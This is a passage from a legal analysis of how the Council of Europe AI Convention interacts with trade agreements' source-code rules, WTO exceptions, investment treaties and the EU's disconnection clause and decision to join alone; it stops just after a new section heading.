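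## Trade agreements: limits on AI rules and exceptions to those limits

Article 27(1) lets the Convention's Parties keep applying their earlier trade agreements, so what a regulator can do under the Convention depends partly on those agreements. A trade agreement cannot repeal a country's AI law, but the exporting country's government can withdraw trade benefits if it wins a case and the law stays in place. Companies generally cannot bring such cases, except under investment treaties.

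Most of the relevant trade rules are general. Governments may not treat foreign products worse than domestic ones, or write product rules that restrict trade more than necessary. Some newer agreements also contain rules written for software, including bans on demanding source code, the human-readable instructions a program is built from.

### Who may see the source code

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, took its ban on government demands for source code from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States left in 2017. The newer agreement keeps every chapter of the older one except for listed suspensions, according to Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)*. Under Article 14.17, as printed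 by the intellectual property news service IP-Watch (2015), a government may not demand source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person from another member country. The ban covers only mass-market software, and not software used for critical infrastructure. The article does not affect private contracts and lets governments require changes to code that breaks their laws, but it gives regulators no general right to read the code. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group, the chapter excludes government procurement, and members may list measures exempt from the source code ban.

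The agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States (USMCA) has a wider ban and a clearer exception. Article 19.16, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, extends the ban to algorithms expressed in source code and does not limit it to mass-market software. But a regulatory body or judicial authority may require a company to make its code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

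The European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) with Singapore has the broadest exception of the three. Article 11 lets regulators, police, courts and conformity assessment bodies demand code before or after a product goes on sale. Conformity assessment bodies check that products meet legal requirements. Governments often leave this work to private certifiers, which the agreement covers if they exercise powers delegated by a public authority. The demand must help secure compliance with a law that pursues a legitimate public objective, and a footnote gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one example.

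| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban covers | Source code of mass-market software, outside critical infrastructure | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code |
| Regulators | No express right of access | Access for a specific investigation, inspection or examination | Access before or after sale, to secure compliance with the law |
| Courts | Orders in patent disputes | Access for a specific proceeding | Access for judicial proceedings |
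| Conformity assessment bodies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Access, including for private bodies with delegated public powers |

Like the USMCA, the United Kingdom's 2020 agreement with Japan covers algorithms and lets regulators and courts obtain them. The source code article in the UK's agreement with Australia, as published by the UK government, also excludes information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else holds or processes for it. Code that a ministry already has would therefore fall outside the ban.

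### A law that opens model code to an evaluator

Suppose Canada, which belongs to both the USMCA and the CPTPP, passes a law requiring an official evaluator to read the code of any high-risk AI model before it can be sold. An American company wants to sell a model that screens job applicants. The law makes access to a foreign company's code a condition of sale, which the USMCA bans, so the evaluator can demand the code only under the exception.

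The exception covers a "regulatory body". A statutory inspectorate would qualify, but a research institute that tests models and advises ministers might not. The word "specific" is harder to satisfy. The company could argue that the evaluator must have an inquiry open into this model, for a reason particular to that model. Canada could answer that the clause covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and that examining one named model is specific even if every other model gets the same treatment. Canada's reading fits the words, but a panel might hesitate to accept it because it would permit nearly any licensing scheme. Canada would find it much harder to defend a duty to deposit code in a government archive with no examination planned.

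The same law would cause less trouble under the EU–Singapore agreement. An EU evaluator could routinely demand the code before a Singaporean company sold the model there, because the exception covers pre-market checks and does not contain the word "specific". The evaluator would still need to be checking compliance with a law and to keep the code secure. Neither agreement's exception would let a government make the company open its code to a university team doing independent research.

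The AI Act requires less than this hypothetical law. Under Article 74(13), authorities may see the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess conformity and testing and documents have proved insufficient. That power falls well within the exception in the agreement with Singapore.

A Japanese company selling in Canada would rely on the CPTPP. If it had built the model to order for one employer, the software would not be mass-market, so the evaluator could read the code. If it sold a standard product to thousands of employers, the ban would probably apply, and Canada would need one of the general exceptions.

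For many AI systems, the source code is less revealing than the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. None of the three agreements defines source code. An evaluator could argue that the ban does not cover weights, because nobody writes them as instructions. A company relying on the USMCA might reply that the weights are part of an algorithm, which the agreement defines as "a defined sequence of steps". The evaluator has the better argument, because the ban covers only algorithms expressed in source code, but the question is unsettled. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review.

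Critics think the exceptions are too narrow in practice. In comments on that review, Public Citizen (2025) objected that access tied to a specific investigation comes only after someone has documented harm, and that regulators may need the code to establish grounds for investigating. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, argued that the EU's clauses could also severely limit audits of AI, despite their exceptions for public authorities. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) disagreed in its comments on the USMCA, calling the digital rules "sufficiently flexible" and pointing out that other governments had copied many of them. Copying shows that the clauses are popular with negotiators, but it is poor evidence that they leave regulators enough room. Public Citizen's objection is fairly strong against the USMCA, because the exception uses the word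 "specific". EDRi's objection is weaker against the agreement with Singapore when applied to public authorities, and stronger when applied to outside auditors and to kinds of oversight that nobody has designed yet.

### The general exceptions

A law that breaches a trade rule may still be lawful under a general exception. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lists the exceptions for goods, and Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has a similar list for services. Later agreements often incorporate these lists. The government that invokes an exception has to prove that its law qualifies, as the trade law scholar Mavroidis explains in a United Nations lecture.

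The law must first pursue an aim on the list. Both lists include public morals, the protection of life and health, and compliance with other laws that are themselves consistent with trade rules. The list for services also includes public order, and it gives laws on fraud prevention, privacy and safety as examples of those other laws. Neither list includes human rights, democracy or non-discrimination, so Canada would have to present its law on hiring models as a matter of public morals or public order, or as a way of enforcing its employment and privacy statutes.

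A Party could not defend a measure simply by citing the AI Convention. In a 2006 dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the exception for enforcing "laws or regulations" refers to rules in a country's domestic legal system, and does not cover measures to make another country honour a treaty. A Party would therefore do better to write the Convention's duties into a statute and defend the measure as enforcing that statute.

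For most aims, the government must next show that the measure is necessary. A panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives that were reasonably available and would protect people equally well. This would probably be the hardest step for a source code law. The exporting country could propose that the evaluator run test applications through the model or inspect its training records. Canada would need evidence that these checks miss faults that reading the code would reveal.

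The last requirement comes from the introductory paragraph of each article, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. Bartels (2015) explains that the chapeau adds conditions to the right to adopt a measure for one of the listed aims. A government may not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. Canada would fail this requirement if its evaluator read the code of American models but, without a good reason, approved similar French models without reading theirs.

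These defences have a poor record. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use the two articles since the WTO began in 1995, of which two succeeded. Tribunals considered the exception in 40 of the cases and rejected it in 38:

| Reason for failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The measure did not fit the listed aim | 9 |
| The measure was not necessary, or not closely enough related to the aim | 17 |
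| The measure failed the chapeau | 12 |

Rangel wrote the report for Public Citizen, which campaigns against these rules, and the headline figure somewhat overstates the problem. It leaves out France's asbestos ban because the Appellate Body found no breach that needed excusing, although it agreed that the ban met the terms of the exception. Rangel's figures also show that defending governments lose about 91 percent of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, which is not much lower than the 96 percent they lose in cases involving the exceptions. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win, and the count omits laws that nobody challenges.

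Both successes concerned conservation, one over shrimp fishing that killed sea turtles and the other over dolphin-safe tuna labels. In both cases the United States had lost an earlier round and then changed its rules. A conservation measure has only to "relate to" its aim, while most AI laws would face the necessity test, which is stricter. Rangel found that governments failed the "relate to" test 37.5 percent of the time and the necessity test 61 percent of the time. A government that fails under the chapeau, as happened twelve times, can sometimes correct the way it applies a law without giving up the law's aim.

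A recent case suggests that governments will not easily be able to use public morals to get around the gaps in the lists. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), a WTO panel on 30 January 2026 rejected the argument that American clean energy tax credits were necessary to protect public morals, including norms against unfair competition. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, leaving the ruling in what Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, calls "a legal void". But tax credits that favour domestic producers are very different from an AI safety law, and a government that banned manipulative chatbots for children would have a much more conventional argument about morals.

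### International standards under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement

The WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement covers compulsory rules about the characteristics of goods. It would apply to AI in a car, a toy or a medical scanner, but not to a chatbot offered only as an online service. The agreement, unlike a savings clause, defers to documents that standards bodies have written and will write.

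Under Article 2.4, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues one of the objectives the agreement names, such as safety, and follows an international standard, a panel presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The complaining country can try to rebut that presumption.

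For AI, this makes the committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission unusually important. If they agreed on a modest reliability test for AI in medical scanners, a country that copied the test would be fairly safe from challenge. A country that set a stricter test would lose the presumption but could still win the case. In a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines, the Appellate Body held that the complaining country must show that the international standard is effective and appropriate for the regulating country's objectives. A government that seeks a higher level of safety can therefore argue that the standard does not achieve it.

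The main AI standard so far gives governments little to copy. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, while the rules on technical regulations mostly concern what a product must be like. The AI Convention, a binding human rights treaty, cannot fill the gap because the trade agreement defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". An AI law that follows the Convention therefore does not gain the protection in trade law that it would gain by following a voluntary standard.

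Article 23 of the EU–Singapore agreement uses the same definitions and commits both sides to encouraging work on international standards. They must also "endeavour" to encourage such work for services in emerging areas of the digital economy. This could eventually bring the rules for chatbots closer to those for goods.

### Treaties that prevail over trade duties

Trade negotiators can also make another treaty prevail over their own agreement. Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the USMCA replaced in 2020, listed treaties on endangered species, ozone and hazardous waste, along with two bilateral agreements on waste and border pollution. The "specific trade obligations" in these agreements prevailed if they were inconsistent with NAFTA. A government with several equally effective and reasonably available ways of complying with them had to choose the one least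 inconsistent with NAFTA.

Article 1.3 of the USMCA lists seven environmental treaties. Compared with NAFTA's list, it adds treaties on whaling, wetlands and pollution from ships but drops the hazardous waste convention, which the United States never ratified. A Party may take a measure to comply with a listed treaty despite its trade duties, as long as the measure's primary purpose is not a disguised restriction on trade, but the article does not rank these treaties above the trade agreement. The notes in the World Trade Institute's copy of the text extend this protection to later protocols and amendments that the Party has joined. Unlike NAFTA's clause, Article 1.3 does not require the Party to choose the measure least inconsistent with the trade agreement, so it gives regulators more freedom in that respect.

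None of the CPTPP, the USMCA, the EU–Singapore agreement and the WTO's agreement on electronic commerce gives an AI treaty a comparable place. The CPTPP comes closest to a procedure for such conflicts. Article 1.2 provides for consultations if a member believes that the CPTPP is inconsistent with another agreement it shares with a fellow member. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have all signed the AI Convention and could use Article 1.2 once they became Parties to the Convention, but the article does not determine which treaty prevails.

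Adding the Convention to a list like NAFTA's would achieve little, because the Convention contains no specific trade obligations like the endangered species treaty's requirement of permits for shipments. The USMCA's wording would suit it better, since it protects any measure taken to comply with a listed treaty. But the Convention gives its Parties so much choice of means that an exporter could still argue that a strict measure went beyond what compliance required. A more effective clause would protect measures that carry out the Convention's aims, whether or not the Convention requires them. Rangel proposes a stronger provision for future trade agreements, giving human rights treaties precedence in a conflict.

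### The WTO electronic commerce agreement and other deals in 2026

In March 2026, a group of WTO members adopted the *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Adding the agreement to WTO law requires consensus among all members, which the group had sought without success in February and December 2025. The group therefore decided to apply the agreement among themselves for now, using a copy of the WTO's dispute procedures with arbitration in place of appeals. The interim arrangement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts once for each of its member states, so the EU and 18 others would be enough.

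The agreement's legal status is still disputed. It had 67 participants by July 2026, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that several other governments had questioned the participants' use of the WTO's secretariat and director-general. The United States, which had not joined, insisted that it was not a WTO agreement. On 24 September, the participants circulated written replies to India's questions. Some participants were still considering whether to accept the agreement. Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027, according to an official notice reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *WTO*.

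The agreement is notable to AI regulators mainly because it has no article on source code or AI. The United States withdrew its support for source code rules in these talks in October 2023. Article 35 lets the participants return to outstanding issues later, so the omission may not be permanent. Under Article 3, nothing in the agreement diminishes a Party's rights and obligations under WTO law, but no similar clause protects human rights treaties.

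The agreement incorporates the general exceptions and adds a separate one for personal data. Article 25 permits any measure to protect personal data and privacy, as long as the country's law provides generally available ways to transfer data abroad. A government relying on it does not have to prove that the measure is necessary. Negotiators wrote no such exception for AI, although Article 25 shows that they can write a generous one for a subject they care about.

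The EU–Singapore agreement was in force by the start of February 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement establishing rules for cross-border digital trade* (2026). Besides its provisions on source code, the agreement limits laws that require companies to store or process data locally. Either side may restrict data flows for the sake of trustworthy AI, but only as far as necessary and without arbitrary discrimination. Under Article 41(3), nothing in the agreement requires either side to breach WTO law. The two sides cooperate on AI itself under a separate partnership.

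The older agreements may change too. PECC (2025), a network that advises Pacific governments on economic policy, urged a comprehensive review of the CPTPP's digital rules because of advances in AI and new international conventions. For the USMCA review, the ICPA tracker found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts.

### Whether investors can get around exceptions

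Investment treaties protect companies that invest in another country, and many let the company sue the government directly before an arbitration tribunal. An AI developer with a data centre or subsidiary there might bring a claim if a new AI law destroyed the value of its business. Drafters can try to prevent such claims with a carve-out for regulation. Using climate policy as the main example, Hatibie (2024) argues in *Craving Climate Carveouts* that companies can often get around these clauses.

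The argument relies heavily on *Eco Oro v. Colombia*. Colombia ended a Canadian company's mining rights in an area it had declared an environmental zone. Its treaty with Canada provided that "nothing in this Agreement" prevented necessary environmental measures, and both governments told the tribunal that the clause protected such measures. The tribunal held that Colombia could protect the area but still had to compensate the company, because the clause did not expressly exclude compensation. If a tribunal read an exception for AI safety the same way, a government that banned a dangerous system could still have to compensate its developer.

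Hatibie describes two further routes. Many investment treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which requires a country to treat investors from one partner no worse than those from any other. A company might use this clause to claim the benefit of another treaty with a weaker exception for regulation. It might also sue under a different treaty. The CPTPP lets its members block investment claims over tobacco control, but they had about forty other investment agreements with one another that tobacco companies could use.

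The same essay contains much of the material for a reply. In *Al-Tamimi v. Oman*, a case about a mining company that had lost its licence, the tribunal used the treaty's environmental provisions to interpret Oman's obligations to the investor and gave Oman wide discretion. In *CMS v. Argentina*, the tribunal refused to let a company escape an exception merely because other treaties lacked one. Investors have also failed to use most-favoured-nation clauses to regain treaty protection for an excluded type of investment. Tribunals can reject a claim as an abuse if a company moved its legal home just before a foreseeable change in the law. Even in *Eco Oro*, where the reasoning suggested a worse outcome for Colombia, the tribunal awarded no damages in 2024 because it found that the company had not proved its loss.

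Tribunals are not bound by each other's decisions, so the next claimant can still cite either line of cases. However, how well a clause protects AI rules depends heavily on its drafting. A tribunal could apply the reasoning in *Eco Oro* to a clause that merely permits regulation. A clause that bars claims over AI measures, as the CPTPP does for tobacco, would prevent a tribunal from hearing those claims under that treaty. A company could still look for another treaty without such a clause, so governments would also have to amend their older investment agreements.

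## The European Union's clause in the Council of Europe convention

The Convention also overlaps with EU law, which regulates AI in far more detail than any trade agreement does. Article 27(2), a disconnection clause, deals with this overlap. The EU asked for such a clause before serious negotiations began. But it later decided to join the Convention without its member states, and the main part of the clause addresses only those states.

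### What Article 27(2) requires

The clause requires "Parties which are members of the European Union" to apply, in their "mutual relations", EU rules on the matters the Convention covers. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, EU rules include court decisions and administrative provisions as well as legislation, and "mutual relations" means relations among member states and between member states and EU institutions.

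Unlike Article 27(1), Article 27(2) has no cut-off date, so it covers rules that the EU adopts or changes later. It also imposes a duty, whereas Article 27(1) gives an option, although the Explanatory Report says Article 27(2) "permits" member states to apply EU law. Whether it is a duty or a permission matters little in practice, because EU law already binds them.

Suppose Belgium and the Netherlands were both Parties and their welfare agencies shared software for detecting fraud. If the Dutch government thought Belgium had documented the software badly, it would have to rely on EU law rather than the Convention's rules on documentation. Japan, if it were a Party, could still hold Belgium to the Convention.

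Japan could do so because of one of the clause's two limits, under which EU rules apply "without prejudice to its full application with other Parties". A state can charge different tariffs on German and Japanese goods, but it cannot sensibly assess a welfare system's risks for Japan's benefit and skip the assessment for Germany's. So as long as one Party outside the EU can demand full performance, Belgium has to meet the Convention's standard for everyone the system affects. The clause would then mainly change which governments may complain. It would have more effect on duties that states perform for one another, such as the exchange of information under Article 25.

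The other limit protects the Convention's object and purpose, and it is as vague here as in Article 27(1). An EU rule that exempted small, harmless systems from documentation requirements would probably respect this limit, but one that exempted all public authorities from oversight of their AI systems probably would not.

A second sentence extends the clause to other Parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". According to the Explanatory Report, this sentence is meant for countries that take part in the EU's internal market or receive similar treatment. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are the obvious candidates, since they belong to that market through the European Economic Area (EEA). New EU laws do not bind them automatically, because a joint committee must first add each law to the EEA agreement. The words "to the extent" also let a Party apply EU rules on some subjects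 and the Convention on others. Norway could apply EU rules to AI in medical devices and the Convention to AI in its prisons, if EU law bound it only on the first subject.

### Older disconnection clauses and their critics

The Council of Europe has used disconnection clauses since the late 1980s. Under Article 27 of its 1989 convention on cross-border television, members of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, were to apply Community rules among themselves and "not therefore apply the rules arising from this Convention", except on subjects where the Community had no rule. The clause did not mention the convention's object and purpose.

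Three 2005 conventions, on terrorism, human trafficking and money laundering, used a more careful formula with both of the limits now in Article 27(2). The formula also let EU rules displace the treaty only "in so far as" they governed the subject and applied to the specific case. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), which the chair of the AI negotiations proposed that June, repeated this formula.

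The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued in July, then omitted both limits and only required EU members to apply EU rules in their mutual relations. The draft used asterisks to mark provisions that negotiators had not yet discussed. This provision had no asterisk, so they had apparently agreed to it for the time being. The December 2023 draft contained the same sentence, but it was unsettled again. The final text restored both limits.

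| Text | Protects object and purpose | Expressly protects other Parties | Where the EU has no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 television convention | No | No | The convention applies |
| 2005 conventions and June 2022 AI draft | Yes | Yes | The convention applies |
| July and December 2023 AI drafts | No | No | Not stated |
| Final AI Convention | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

The final text did not restore the words "in so far as". The Convention presumably still fills any gap in EU law, because a state cannot apply a rule that does not exist. But the EU sometimes leaves a practice unregulated on purpose, and a member state could then argue that this freedom is itself part of the EU rules. The 2005 formula would have made that argument harder.

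Critics have objected to disconnection clauses in general. The International Law Commission's 2006 study of fragmentation reported that some experts doubted whether the clauses were lawful. The study concluded that the other parties' consent makes them valid, but found it hard to see how they could avoid eroding a treaty's coherence, especially when they are unconditional. During the work on the trafficking convention, human rights groups also feared that EU states would use such a clause to fall back on EU rules that protected victims less well.

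The European Community and its member states defended the clause in a declaration when the Council of Europe adopted the 2005 conventions. They explained that member states had transferred some of their powers to the Community and could not apply a treaty directly among themselves on matters the Community now governed. They added that the clause was not meant to reduce the rights of any party outside the Community.

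This defence is convincing on the rights of outsiders, at least where the clause expressly preserves the treaty's full application between them and EU states. It is less convincing on coherence, because other governments accept a treaty whose content they know, while EU states accept it together with a body of law that they can later change without the other parties' agreement. Whether the clause weakens standards depends on the subject. For AI, EU law is currently much more detailed than the Convention, so applying EU law instead would seldom leave people with less protection. That could change if the EU relaxed its rules.

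### What the EU asked for in 2022

The EU's demands are on record from August 2022, when the European Commission (2022), in its *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision*, proposed 24 instructions for the EU's negotiators. Four of them bear directly on the relationship between the Convention and other law:

- The Convention should be compatible with the proposed AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process".
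- It should be in line with the EU's trade commitments and avoid unnecessary or unjustified restrictions on trade.
- It should include a disconnection clause for EU member states.
- It should allow the EU itself to become a Party.

The EU's request that the treaty be compatible with the AI Act was unusual because the Act's final content was still unknown. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU's legislators were still debating it during the treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the EU adopted the AI Act less than a month later, on 13 June.

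The Commission's instructions needed approval from the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) shows the instructions as of October, after the member states had commented. The demands on trade, the disconnection clause and general compatibility with the AI Act were unchanged. However, a companion instruction now required the Convention's provisions to be "consistent with the objectives and the provisions" of the AI Act, where the Commission had written "fully compatible".

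The October draft offered two versions of that companion instruction. One would also have required the Convention to match the AI Act's scope, which would have kept national security out of the talks. The ministers adopted their decision on 21 November, with the final instructions in an addendum. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) contains a recital on national security and an article on shared powers that had appeared only in the version without that requirement. This suggests that the ministers did not insist on an identical scope, though the decision's wording alone cannot prove it.

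The chair's draft of June 2022 already contained a disconnection clause, seven weeks before the Commission made its recommendation. Such clauses were familiar in Council of Europe treaties, and the EU was asking negotiators to keep this one, so it did not have to extract the clause from reluctant partners. The evidence of EU influence is stronger on trade agreements. The June draft did not mention them, while the final Explanatory Report expressly counts them among the agreements that Article 27(1) preserves. The EU wanted this, but other exporting countries in the negotiations had the same interest.

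The EU's institutions disagreed about how much of the Convention fell within the EU's exclusive competence, meaning matters on which only the EU may conclude treaties. This question became more important later. The ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within that competence, and their decision left member states free to sign and ratify the Convention themselves. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called the limit on its negotiations legally incorrect and added that, judging by the first draft, the whole Convention might fall within the EU's exclusive competence. If it did, member states would have no grounds for joining, and a clause about relations among them would have little purpose.

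### The decision to join alone

The Commission's view of competence prevailed. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), adopted on 21 April 2026, approved the Convention on the EU's behalf and stated in its recitals that "only the Union should become a party". The EU's founding treaties give it exclusive power to conclude an agreement that may affect its common rules or alter their scope, and the ministers found that the Convention and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent".

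Under Article 3 of the decision, the Convention "shall be implemented in the Union exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law, where applicable. The recitals' examples of this other law include the directives on discrimination, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act on online platforms, and the rules on political advertising and defective products. The Commission's proposal of June 2025 contained the same restriction, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025). One of the declarations attached to the decision applies the same approach to private companies.

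Inside the EU, the word "exclusively" means that a member state cannot cite the Convention as a reason to pass a separate AI law. The EU does not plan an implementing law of its own either. The decision has no such effect on Japan or the United Kingdom. If the AI Act fell short of something the Convention requires, the EU would be in breach, whatever its ministers had decided about implementation, because international organisations, like states, cannot use their internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

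The decision may also leave gaps, because the two instruments coincide to a large extent but not completely. Article 19 of the Convention, for example, requires Parties to seek to ensure that important questions about AI are publicly discussed, as appropriate. If no EU rule covers the use of AI in a particular national service, such as a school inspectorate, it is unclear who would organise that discussion, because the member state is not a Party and the decision recognises only EU law as a means of implementation. Under the 2005 formula, with member states as Parties, the treaty would have applied directly to anything EU law did not cover.

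### Who has signed and ratified

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. On 23 October 2026 this was still the only ratification. The Dutch Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, then listed 21 signatories:

| Group | Signatories | Ratifications |
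|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| EU member states | 0 | 0 |
| Other Council of Europe members, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
| States outside the Council of Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) | 5 | 0 |

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five. Because the EU's 27 members are staying out, the three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last required ratification, so on the October figures this could not happen before 1 February 2027.

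Until then the Convention does not bind the EU as a treaty in force, but the EU does have a lighter duty. Under the general law of treaties, a state or organisation that has consented to a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect, unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

### A clause with nobody to apply it

No EU member state has signed the Convention, and the EU, in its own decision, instructed them not to. The first sentence of Article 27(2) covers Parties that are members of the EU. Read literally, it therefore applies to nobody, since the EU is not a member of itself.

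The Explanatory Report offers some support for a wider reading, because it includes relations between member states and EU institutions. It also refers to the full application of the Convention between "the European Union or Parties that are members" of the Union and the other Parties. But these passages explain how the clause works once member states have joined, and they do not make a state outside the Convention a Party.

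Under the EU's founding treaties, agreements that the EU concludes still bind its member states as well as its institutions. EU law would therefore require France to respect the Convention, and the Commission could take France to the EU's Court of Justice if it did not. But France would have no direct relationship with Germany under the Convention. Joining as a single Party thus achieves the purpose of a disconnection clause more thoroughly than the clause itself would, because the member states have no mutual relations under the Convention.

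Among the 27 member states, it is therefore the decision of April 2026 that determines which law applies and keeps them from becoming Parties. Joining without its member states gives the EU no extra freedom towards the rest of the world, because Article 27(2) never relieved anyone of duties to Parties outside the EU, and the EU would owe those duties in full. Japan would, however, have to take a complaint about a French welfare system to the EU, because France would owe Japan nothing under the Convention.

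The sentence that extends the clause to non-members could apply in practice before the rest of the clause does. If Norway and Iceland ratified the convention and the AI Act bound them both through the EEA, they would apply the same EU rules between themselves. The clause would then govern relations between two states outside the EU but would still have no effect on relations between any two EU members.

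### Twenty-seven votes

A dispute over voting could still change the arrangement. The final text does not specify how many votes the EU has in the Conference of the Parties. In the December 2023 draft, the secretariat proposed that the EU cast as many votes as it had member states "which are Contracting Parties". This would have given the EU no votes if it joined without any of its member states. The negotiators left the proposal out of the final text.

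According to the recitals of the 2026 decision, the EU will aim for 27 votes when the Parties write the conference's rules of procedure. The Parties must adopt these rules by consensus within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force, so one Party that keeps objecting can block the request. A Party could object that the EU would hold a majority, 27 of 47 votes, if all 21 signatories ratified and each state had one vote. It could also cite the Explanatory Report, which describes the conference as ensuring "equal participation of all Parties".

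As a fallback, the recitals say that if the EU cannot obtain 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the member states receive the power to join alongside it. This makes refusal less attractive to the other Parties, since they might face 27 more governments, each with a vote. The threat is only partly credible, because every member state would have to ratify through its own national procedure, and some might be slow or unwilling. The first sentence of Article 27(2) currently has no states to apply to, but it would apply to the member states if they joined, so the clause is best understood for now as a provision held in reserve for that case.

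How many votes the EU has in the conference is disputed, but the number has limited importance because the conference's interpretations are not binding and an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it. Extra votes would not help the EU call a meeting, because Article 23 lets a majority of the Parties request one and the EU counts as one Party however many votes it has. They would mainly help it shape the conference's interpretations, which could matter if another government argued that EU law did not meet the Convention's standard.

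### When the AI Act changes

Such an argument is more likely if the EU weakens or delays its own rules. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package that would tie the start of these duties to the availability of technical standards and other support. They would begin in December 2027 at the latest, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

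The Commission made this proposal while the EU was preparing to ratify, and the decision of April 2026 does not commit the EU to keeping the AI Act as it stood. The decision refers to the AI Act and other EU law without specifying a version, and Article 27(2) refers to EU rules the same way. A change to the AI Act therefore automatically changes how the EU implements the Convention.

The Convention still sets a minimum, because the EU must comply with its articles whatever EU law contains at the time. How much this protects depends on how demanding those articles are, and the simplification package offers some useful comparisons:

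| Change the Commission proposed | What the Convention requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such knowledge | Article 20: each Party "shall encourage and promote adequate digital literacy and digital skills" | Compatible |
| End public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk despite their field of use | Article 16: measures must include documentation of risks and impacts | Compatible if providers still document their assessment |
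| Postpone the duties for high-risk systems | Article 16: each Party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Arguable while the delay lasts |

The delay is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the Convention. On the proposed dates and the October ratification figures, the Convention could enter into force up to ten months before the duties for hiring and credit software began to apply. During that time, another Party could object that Article 16 requires monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The EU could answer that it already bans the most harmful practices, that the GDPR requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, and that the Convention lets each Party scale its measures to the risk. This answer would probably be good enough for software that scores loan applicants, but it is weaker on testing before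 first use, which the GDPR does not generally require, and on systems that process no personal data.

If the EU repealed the high-risk rules completely, it would need other measures to cover documentation, monitoring and testing across the public sector, and data protection law alone would probably not be enough. Those measures could be much lighter than the AI Act, because the Convention specifies no accuracy threshold, certification procedure or level of fines. It requires the EU to have a working system for managing the risks of AI but lets the EU decide how strict that system is.

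EU courts could in principle enforce this minimum. The Court of Justice ranks agreements that the EU has concluded above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act, and it interprets legislation consistently with them where it can. A lawyer for a rejected job applicant could use the Convention to argue that an unclear provision should be read in the applicant's favor. Persuading the court to strike down an amendment would be much harder, because the court generally tests legislation only against treaty provisions that are unconditional and sufficiently precise. Article 16 is unlikely to meet that test because it uses the phrase "where appropriate" and calls for graduated measures.

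Other governments can object mostly by political means. Article 24 requires the EU to report on how it has implemented the Convention within two years of becoming a Party, and other governments could use the conference to ask why a promised safeguard had not started. They could also propose an amendment that sets a stricter standard, but under Article 28 every Party, including the EU, would have to accept it.

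## Duties defined by domestic law, in the convention and in non-binding texts

The EU can cite the AI Act to show how it carries out the Convention. A government with no AI law can cite nothing as specific, and many of the Convention's duties refer to the law it already has. Some of these references only let the government choose how to fulfil a duty. Others determine what the duty requires, so a country whose law protects people poorly might owe them less under the Convention.

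### Existing law as a way of complying

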